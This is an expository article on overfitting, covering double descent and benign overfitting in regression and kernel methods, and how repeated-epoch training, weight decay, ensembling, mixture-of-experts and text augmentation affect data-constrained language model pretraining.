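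Early stopping often removes the peak in test error too. In the *Deep Double Descent* experiments, most peaks disappeared at the best stopping time, although one remained for networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. So the peak mostly affects models trained without regularisation until they barely fit the data.

### When an exact fit does almost no harm

Suppose there are 100 training examples and the noise has variance 1. Five strong predictors have variance 1 and squared coefficients that add up to 1. Another 10,000 weak predictors have variance 0.001 and no effect on the outcome. The smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly give a squared error on new data of about 1.06. Least squares on the five strong predictors alone would give 1.05.

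The weak predictors do the work of a ridge penalty. Ridge with any $\lambda$ can be written as

$$\hat\beta_\lambda=X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

The weak predictors add a matrix close to $10I$ to $XX^\top$, because the squares of each example's 10,000 weak values add up to about 10, and the weak values of different examples are nearly unrelated. The strong predictors' coefficients are therefore almost the same as in a ridge regression with $\lambda=10$. The 10,000 weak predictors get tiny coefficients that fit the leftover noise, and their contributions nearly cancel on new cases.

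Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out in general when this happens. Rotate the predictors into uncorrelated combinations, and let $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$ be their variances over new cases, scaled so that $v_1=1$. Two quantities measure how many directions remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}v_i}{v_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}v_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}v_i^2}.$$

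If the remaining directions are $m$ in number and have equal variances, both equal $m$. Uneven variances make them smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. Up to constant factors, the noise in the training outcomes then adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the error on new data. The first part is the usual cost of estimating $k^*$ coefficients, and the second is the cost of spreading the rest of the noise over the weak directions. Bartlett and colleagues call the variances benign if $k^*/n$, $n/R_{k^*}$ and $r_0/n$ all go to zero as $n$ grows. The condition on $r_0/n$ keeps the weak directions from shrinking the real effects too much.

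An exact fit is harmless if a few directions carry the signal and the noise is spread over far more than $n$ weak directions, which have similar variances and a total variance that is small compared with $n$. In the example, $k^*=5$ and $R_5=10{,}000$, so the formula gives $0.05+0.01=0.06$. The earlier model with 1,000 equal predictors has a noise term of only about 0.1, but it predicts badly because it loses most of the signal ($r_0/n=10$).

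The conditions are hard to meet if the variances stay fixed while $n$ grows. Variances proportional to $1/(i\ln^2(i+1))$ are benign, but those proportional to $i^{-1.1}$ fall too fast. Many more patterns of variance are benign if the number of predictors grows faster than $n$. The theorem also assumes that the linear model is right on average at every input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that without this assumption the smallest exact fit generally does not approach the best linear prediction, and concludes that benign overfitting should not be expected in linear regression as a rule.

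### Penalties of zero or less

Weak predictors can also cause too much shrinkage. If the example has a million of them with a total variance of 50, an exact fit shrinks the strong coefficients like a ridge regression with $\lambda=50$. Each strong coefficient has a squared value of 0.2, so the ideal penalty for them is only $1/0.2=5$. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that the best explicit penalty is the ideal penalty minus the amount the weak predictors already supply, so here it is $5-50=-45$.

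The formula for $\hat\beta_\lambda$ still works with a negative $\lambda$ as long as $XX^\top+\lambda I$ is positive definite. After allowing for the noise that the weak predictors add to predictions, the best penalty here is about −41, which lowers the error on new data from about 1.14 to 1.05. Cross-validation cannot find this penalty if it tries only positive values.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, studied ridge regression on simulated and real data with far more predictors than examples. They found that no positive penalty improved on the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, and that the best penalty was sometimes negative. They also proved that this can happen in a simplified model where a few combinations of predictors vary much more than the rest.

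This doesn't contradict Hoerl and Kennard's theorem in favour of a positive penalty, because the theorem requires a unique least-squares solution and so at most $n$ predictors. It also doesn't apply when all predictors have equal variance, where Hastie and colleagues show that tuned ridge with a positive penalty always beats the exact fit in large samples. In the $n=100$ example, the best ridge errors at 110, 200 and 1,000 predictors are 1.64, 1.78 and 1.95, all below the error of 2 from predicting zero.

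### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Real models that fit noisy data exactly usually suffer some harm, but only a limited amount. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore sort training procedures by what happens to their error as the training set grows without limit:

| Class | Squared error tends to | Error rate with $K$ balanced classes tends to | Examples |
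|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $\sigma^2$ | the lowest possible | ridge-type kernel regression, networks stopped early |
| Tempered | a finite value above $\sigma^2$ | a value between the lowest possible and guessing | nearest neighbour with $k=1$, networks trained to an exact fit |
| Catastrophic | infinity | guessing, $1-1/K$ | a polynomial through every point, least squares at $p=n$ |

The nearest-neighbour model is the easiest tempered case to check. With enough data, the nearest neighbour is almost at the new point, so the error tends to $2\sigma^2$, the same error that any exact fit has on new labels at its training inputs.

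Mallinar and colleagues derive the classes for kernel regression, which is least squares on a very long, often infinite, list of functions of the inputs. If the variance of the $i$-th function falls like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the error of the exact fit tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$. The variances proportional to $i^{-1.1}$, which just missed being benign, therefore give an error only 10% above $\sigma^2$. If the variances fall faster than any power, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, the exact fit is catastrophic. Any fixed positive penalty makes all these cases benign.

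For the Laplace kernel, another common choice, $\alpha=(d+1)/d$ with $d$ inputs, so the limit is $1.1\sigma^2$ with ten inputs. The derivation treats the functions as Gaussian, which can be inaccurate. With one input, the formula gives $2\sigma^2$, but the Laplace fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, and averaging the noise of two neighbours along such a line gives an error of $\frac53\sigma^2$.

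For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels, then trained image networks until they fit the data exactly. As the number of training images grew, the error on correctly labelled test images levelled off above zero, at a value that rose by roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of flipped labels. On a two-digit recognition task, they also stopped training at the best time, and the error then came close to zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels.

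In some of Nakkiran and colleagues' runs with 10% wrong labels, networks trained to the end predicted better than the same networks at their first minimum in test error. So for a given network size and training sample, the second fall in test error can more than offset the harm from fitting noise. But the later results suggest that this harm does not go away with more data. Those results come from data sets of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether overfitting would be benign or catastrophic on other tasks.

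### A new regime, or the old account measured properly

Belkin and colleagues present double descent as an extension of the textbook curve, with a classical regime up to the threshold and a modern one beyond it. Curth and colleagues object, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), that the number of parameters is the wrong measure for the horizontal axis. For example, in the random forest experiments, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data, and then increased the number of trees. Enlarging the tree makes the model follow the training data more closely, while adding trees smooths the predictions by averaging across them. Plotting both changes on one axis makes a reduction in variance look like an increase in complexity.

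The linear example supports the objection. Patil and colleagues express complexity as the size of an equivalent least-squares fit, and we can do the same using the noise that reaches predictions at new inputs. An exact fit with $p>n$ predictors passes as much noise to these predictions as least squares on $n(n-1)/(p-1)$ predictors. For $n=100$, that is 91 predictors at $p=110$, 50 at $p=200$ and 10 at $p=1{,}000$. By this measure the model gets simpler as $p$ grows past $n$, and its bias rises while its variance falls, as expected under the old account. The measure has to use new inputs because every exact fit has $n$ degrees of freedom at the training inputs.

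Still, one number is not enough to predict the error. Least squares on 50 predictors that contain all the signal has an error of 2.0, while the exact fit on 200 predictors has an error of 2.5 because it misses half the signal.

Wilson takes a similar position on neural networks in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson points out that double descent has been known for three decades and that a linear model shows it as clearly as a ResNet-18 image network does. Past the peak in test error, larger networks fit the training data about equally well but can be compressed further, so they are simpler by that measure.

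The random-label experiment is a difficulty for this side. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the argument that these networks must be able to represent more than simple functions, because they can fit random labels. Any measure that rescues the old account must therefore describe the particular function that training finds on the particular data, not the family it comes from. A small sum of squared coefficients is one candidate, but Zhang and colleagues found that it can mislead. When they preprocessed MNIST images before an exact kernel fit, the norm of the solution rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

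I see little left to dispute about linear models except the name, because the ordinary formulas for bias and variance produce the whole curve. The disagreement about deep networks is more substantial, since nobody has a measure of complexity that reliably predicts the error without test data.

The experiments with wrong labels also show that the peak depends on the task. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. With correct labels, test error fell steadily as the networks widened, and a peak appeared only when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had a peak even without added label errors. Belkin and colleagues had suggested that such curves stayed unnoticed for so long because most statistical practice uses regularisation, which flattens the peak. According to *Not All Explanations for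 Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), studies of how error changes with size in language models and image transformers generally do not find double descent.

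## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

The image networks in the double descent experiments trained on the same pictures for up to 4,000 epochs, but most large language models before 2023 trained on their text only once, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Language models are starting to train on the same text repeatedly because new text is running short, and this repetition brings back ordinary overfitting.

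### Why one pass overfits little

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In a single pass through the training data, the model has never trained on the text it is predicting, so its training loss stays close to its loss on new text.

Suppose a web page contains a phone number. On the first training pass, a model can do little better than guess the digits, which gives a loss of about 2.3 per digit. After many passes, it can reproduce the number, so its training loss on those digits is close to zero, but this does not help it predict any other page.

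Developers repeat text because computing power grows faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3%, while the computation spent on pre-training (the first, general stage of training) grows fourfold. Some kinds of text are already scarce. After filtering, one large web collection has only around 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian. GPT-3, released in 2020, made 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia text but less than one over its main web crawl.

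### Counting repeated text as less data

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a language model on new text with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}} .$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the minimum loss, which reflects how unpredictable language is. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers estimate the constants from many small training runs. Training takes about $6pD$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

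The law assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues kept its form but replaced $D$ with a smaller "effective" amount of data. Let $U$ be the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of passes, counting the first. (Their paper counts only the extra passes, $R-1$.) The effective amount is then

$$D'=U\left[1+R^*\big(1-e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\big)\right],$$

where they estimated $R^*$ at about 15. Four passes over a text are worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times one pass.

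"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports results from about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. For the largest size, four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than one pass over 178 billion. This result led to a common rule of thumb that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as training on the same amount of new text.

In practice the loss can rise as passes are added, although in this formula it always falls. Muennighoff and colleagues saw it rise in some of their own runs, such as those with 44 passes, but left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that in 21 of the 80 cases where they could compare the two directly, repeated training ended up worse than a single pass over the same text, which is impossible under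 any law of this type.

### Adding a penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat the benefit and the harm of repetition separately. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs, used it to predict the other runs as if repeated tokens were new, and studied the difference between prediction and result. The difference grew with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrank with more unique text. Their simplest law is

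$$L=E+\frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B}{(UR)^{b}}+c\,(R-1)\,\frac{p}{U}.$$

A repeated token counts as much as a new one in the third term, and the last term is the penalty for overfitting. With a single pass, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

The next table is for 200 million unique tokens and uses the published constants for models trained with the usual weight decay of 0.1, where $c=0.023$. The effective-data column uses $R^*=7.75$, which Lovelace and colleagues estimated from the same runs.

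| Passes | 250M parameters, effective-data formula | 250M parameters, penalty law | 1B parameters, penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.68 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.57 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 3.27 | 3.66 |
| 16 | 3.08 | 3.36 | 4.43 |

Under the penalty law, the smaller model does best with about eight passes and the larger one with about three. Under the effective-data formula, the smaller model would keep improving with more passes.

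For the runs with repeated text, the simple penalty law explains 95% of the variance in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. For Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, it explains 94%, compared with 87% for their formula.

### Larger models and fewer passes

When the unique text and the computing budget are both fixed, $p$ times $R$ is fixed too, so a model twice as large gets half as many passes. In the simple law, this changes the penalty only a little. For example, doubling $p$ while going from eight passes to four cuts the extra passes from seven to three, so the penalty falls by 14%.

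Lovelace and colleagues therefore also fitted a more flexible penalty, which is proportional to

$$\frac{(R-1)^{1.68}\,p^{1.35}}{U^{0.85}} .$$

The harm from extra passes now grows faster than the harm from extra parameters. Going from eight passes to four lowers the penalty by 39%, and when the budget is large, it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes.

They tested this by training the configuration that each law predicts is best. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ operations, with penalties and predictions from the flexible law. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

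| Law used to choose | Parameters | Passes | Penalty | Predicted perplexity | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 700M | 10 | 0.38 | 21.1 | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 950M | 7 | 0.29 | 19.7 | 19.34 |
| Flexible penalty | 2.2B | 3 | 0.14 | 18.5 | 17.73 |

Without the penalty, the predicted loss of the 700-million-parameter model would be 0.10 lower than that of the 2.2-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model's penalty is 0.23 higher, so the law predicts that the larger model will do better. This ranking was correct, although the larger model is about twice the size of any used to fit the law. The choice of configuration depends on the fitted exponents, however. The simple law predicts almost the same perplexity for all three configurations, between 19.2 and 19.6.

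The configuration chosen using the flexible law was also the best of three in two tests with smaller budgets, though in one of them it was only slightly ahead of the next best, at 18.48 against 18.65.

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models trained for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla part of the 2023 formula, which came from another group's training runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs, while new constants fitted to the same runs explain 99%. With the new constants, the 2023 formula also favours larger models.

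### What stays fixed as models grow

Chai and Xiong find nearly the same penalty in their own experiments, with models trained without weight decay or dropout. They compared $R$ passes over $U$ tokens with one pass over $RU$ new tokens. The excess loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

$$0.020\left(\frac{(R-1)\,p}{U}\right)^{1.07}.$$

Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total, roughly the amount that the Chinchilla law suggests. If it reaches that total by making four passes over the same text, the fraction is 0.6 and the excess is about 0.01, which is small enough to explain why four passes seemed to do almost no harm in 2023. With 16 passes, the fraction is 12 and the excess is 0.29. For comparison, small models in these experiments had losses of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 after one pass over new text.

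A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text, whatever the model size. What happened after that depended on whether the amount of unique text grew with the model. With a fixed 1 billion unique tokens, larger models reached their lowest loss much sooner:

| Parameters | 127M | 252M | 511M | 1B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of passes | 15.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

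When Chai and Xiong instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes over web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Larger models need fewer passes only if the amount of text stays the same.

Chai and Xiong's results complicate the advice to prefer larger models. They find that, for a fixed amount of text, extra computation is best used to increase model size and passes together, up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and about five passes, and it rose with any further computation. But they only considered runs with at least five training tokens per parameter, whereas Lovelace and colleagues' winning model had 0.7 and a budget nearly eight times as large. The two results are compatible if a very large model trained briefly can beat a small one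 that has already reached its limit, as Chai and Xiong suggest.

Models trained on web text were still slightly better after 12 passes than after one, while models trained on computer code were 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte worse. Code is more repetitive, so each pass contains less new information.

The order in which text is repeated also matters. Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row instead of going through the whole collection before starting again. This raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, but it also nearly removed the gap between that loss and the loss on the training text. If overfitting is defined as a large gap between the two, the worse model would count as less overfitted.

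### Much stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues tried to find the best model that could be trained on limited text with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, at first with the usual weight decay of 0.1, and tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and making a model ten times larger never lowered the loss by as much as 0.1.

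They then tuned weight decay as well. The best settings were far from the usual ones:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300M | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600M | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With these settings the loss fell steadily as the models grew, staying close to $3.43+0.05/p^{1.02}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters in billions. Kim and colleagues connect this to the finding that a tuned penalty removes the double descent peak in linear regression. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the untuned recipe would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

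Lovelace and colleagues measured what weight decay does to the two sides of their law. They repeated their experiments at four strengths and fitted the constants separately each time:

| Weight decay | Penalty coefficient $c$ | Floor $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

A weight decay of 1.0 removes about 70% of the penalty for repetition, but raises the loss of every model trained for a single pass. Strong weight decay therefore helps only if a model trains on the same text enough times. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that a decay of 1.0 would overtake 0.1 at about $3\times10^{18}$ operations. In their tests, the two settings were close at that point, with perplexities of 22.93 and 23.38. At $10^{19}$ operations, the stronger decay had improved to 20.34, while the weaker one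 had barely changed, at 23.13.

The best weight decay values in the two studies are hard to compare because their effect may depend on the learning rate. If both groups used the version of AdamW that multiplies the decay by the learning rate, then at each study's peak learning rate, Kim and colleagues' decay of 3.2 shrinks the weights by 0.32% per step, and Lovelace and colleagues' decay of 1.0 shrinks them by 0.02%.

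Strong weight decay may also help only when a model is trained from scratch. It did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

### Averaging separately trained models

Kim and colleagues improved the results further by training several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaging their predictions. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. Three models with 300 million parameters did better together than the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size.

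Averaging helps because the models make partly different errors, as the thinned networks in dropout do. Every model also makes some of the same errors because the 200 million tokens are an unusual sample, and averaging cannot remove these.

This also changes the best settings for each model, because bias matters more than variance when models will be averaged. In large groups, training each model for about twice as many passes with half the weight decay worked better, even though each model was then worse on its own. These settings lowered the estimated limit for a large group of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27.

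Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would be 3.17 if both the size and the number of models grew without limit, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained without extra regularisation. The usual recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. Both estimates are extrapolated from small groups of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters each. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

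Running a group of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. To avoid this, the researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text generated by a group of eight models of the same size. The group had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way. Even text generated by a single 300-million-parameter model lowered the loss of a new model of the same size to about 3.43.

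Averaging helped on the mathematical text too. One model trained for several passes answered 35.8% of test questions correctly, and a group of eight answered 40.6%. A single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens, about 18 times as much text, answered 39.2%.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A model may have 244 million parameters but use only 80 million for any one token. It therefore takes less computation to run than an ordinary, or dense, model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token.

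Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared mixture-of-experts and dense models at equal computing cost. They fixed the total number of training tokens at about 20 per active parameter and varied how many were unique, so a run with eight passes used an eighth as much unique text as a run with one. With 80 million active parameters, repetition began to harm the mixture-of-experts models at four passes and the dense models at about eight. The mixture-of-experts models still did better at up to 16 passes because they started from a lower loss, but the dense models did better at 32. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles.

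The total number of parameters determined how quickly a model overfitted. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as much as mixtures with 158 and 244 million in total, although the mixtures used only 80 million per token. This agrees with the penalty laws if $p$ counts every parameter. A mixture with three times as many total parameters then has about three times the simple penalty of a dense model that takes the same compute to run.

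Jha and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. The router's choices settled early. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens went to the same main expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95% did. When the text repeats, each expert is therefore trained on the same small share of it each time. The experts also became more specialised. In a model with 128 experts, removing one raised the loss 2.3 times as much after 32 passes as after a single pass, compared with only 1.1 times as much in a model with 16.

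These experiments used dropout with drop probabilities of 0.1 to 0.4. Dropout made models worse when there was little repetition, as it does in single-pass training, but removed much of the damage from heavy repetition. A coarser method, which randomly sets the whole output of a layer's experts to zero for some tokens, worked about as well under heavy repetition and did less harm under light repetition. With strong dropout or masking, mixtures did better than dense models even at 64 passes. No method fully matched training on the same number of unique tokens.

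Jha and colleagues also tried weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4 and found only small differences, within the noise. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues, whose best values were between 0.8 and 3.2, because the two studies tested different ranges.

Mixing repeated text with other text may limit the harm. When Jha and colleagues repeated scientific papers within a larger amount of unrepeated web text, the loss on scientific text rose more slowly than when they trained on papers alone. Adding web text made no difference for code, perhaps because code is less similar to web text than scientific papers are.

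Looser filtering is a third option. A widely used web collection contains only 2.4% of the raw text it was filtered from. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, one pass over unfiltered text gave better models than 32 passes over the filtered text. They expect the best choice to be between the two.

### Changing the text at each pass

Image researchers have long cropped or flipped training pictures so that a network rarely trains on the same input twice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested similar changes to text. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the optimal amount under the Chinchilla law for a model of that size. When the text was left unchanged, the loss on new text was lowest at epoch 16 and rose afterwards.

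| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half of the texts from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of a text to its end, for half of the texts | 3.947 | 16 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
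| Replace 5%, read right to left and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than hiding tokens, possibly because the model has to work out from the context which tokens are wrong. Moving the middle of a text to the end lowered the best loss slightly but did not delay overfitting, and by epoch 40 the loss was higher than with unchanged text.

Combining methods did not always help. Replacing 15% of the tokens at random and predicting ahead each worked well alone, but together they gave 3.995, nearly as bad as making no change. Both tasks depend on the nearby words, and random replacement corrupts those words.

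Chen and colleagues tested seven modified models on multiple-choice questions, and all seven had higher average scores (41.2% to 43.3%) than the unmodified model (41.0%). Models this small do badly on these tests, so the scores are too noisy to rank the methods. The experiment also used a weight decay of only 0.033, so it does not show how much the modifications would help a strongly regularised model.

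Chai and Xiong tried a gentler change, splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at four passes but lowered it by 0.022 at eight and 0.154 at 16.

### Diffusion-style training

Diffusion language models are trained on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, from almost none to all, and learn to predict the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used Muennighoff and colleagues' framework to compare these models with ordinary ones, which predict from left to right, and found that diffusion models benefited more from repeated text.

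Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, separated the two ingredients, hiding tokens and predicting in both directions. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and averaged their accuracy on six tests:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with tokens hidden from the input | 48.0% |
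| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, drop probability 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Hiding input tokens gave the ordinary model almost all of the diffusion model's gain, and stronger weight decay or dropout gave more. This fits the earlier results on dropout, since hiding tokens is a form of dropout applied to the input. Where dropout was applied also mattered. Dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different words, stopped the loss on new text from rising but barely improved the test scores.

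Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the advantage of diffusion mostly disappears once both kinds of model have strong weight decay. With 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters, the losses on new text were:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong, tuned for the ordinary model | 3.42 | 3.48 |

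The earlier comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both ordinary and diffusion models, which is too weak for an ordinary model that sees the same text many times. The figures for diffusion models are upper bounds on their true loss, so the small difference in the second row does not show that ordinary models are better.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether hiding tokens helps when weight decay is already strong. At each step they computed an ordinary model's loss on the original text and on a copy with some tokens hidden, and trained the model on the sum. This lowered the loss on new text for every model size and random seed. The loss fell by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion, from 3.347 to 3.317. The method also lowered the loss on a collection of computer code without new tuning.

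These gains are much smaller than the 0.1 that Chen and colleagues got from hiding tokens with weak weight decay, though the two methods are not identical. Strong weight decay seems to provide much of the benefit that hiding tokens gives a weakly regularised model. The remaining benefit still has some value when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for collections of 200 to 400 million tokens, it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but their method processes every text twice per step.
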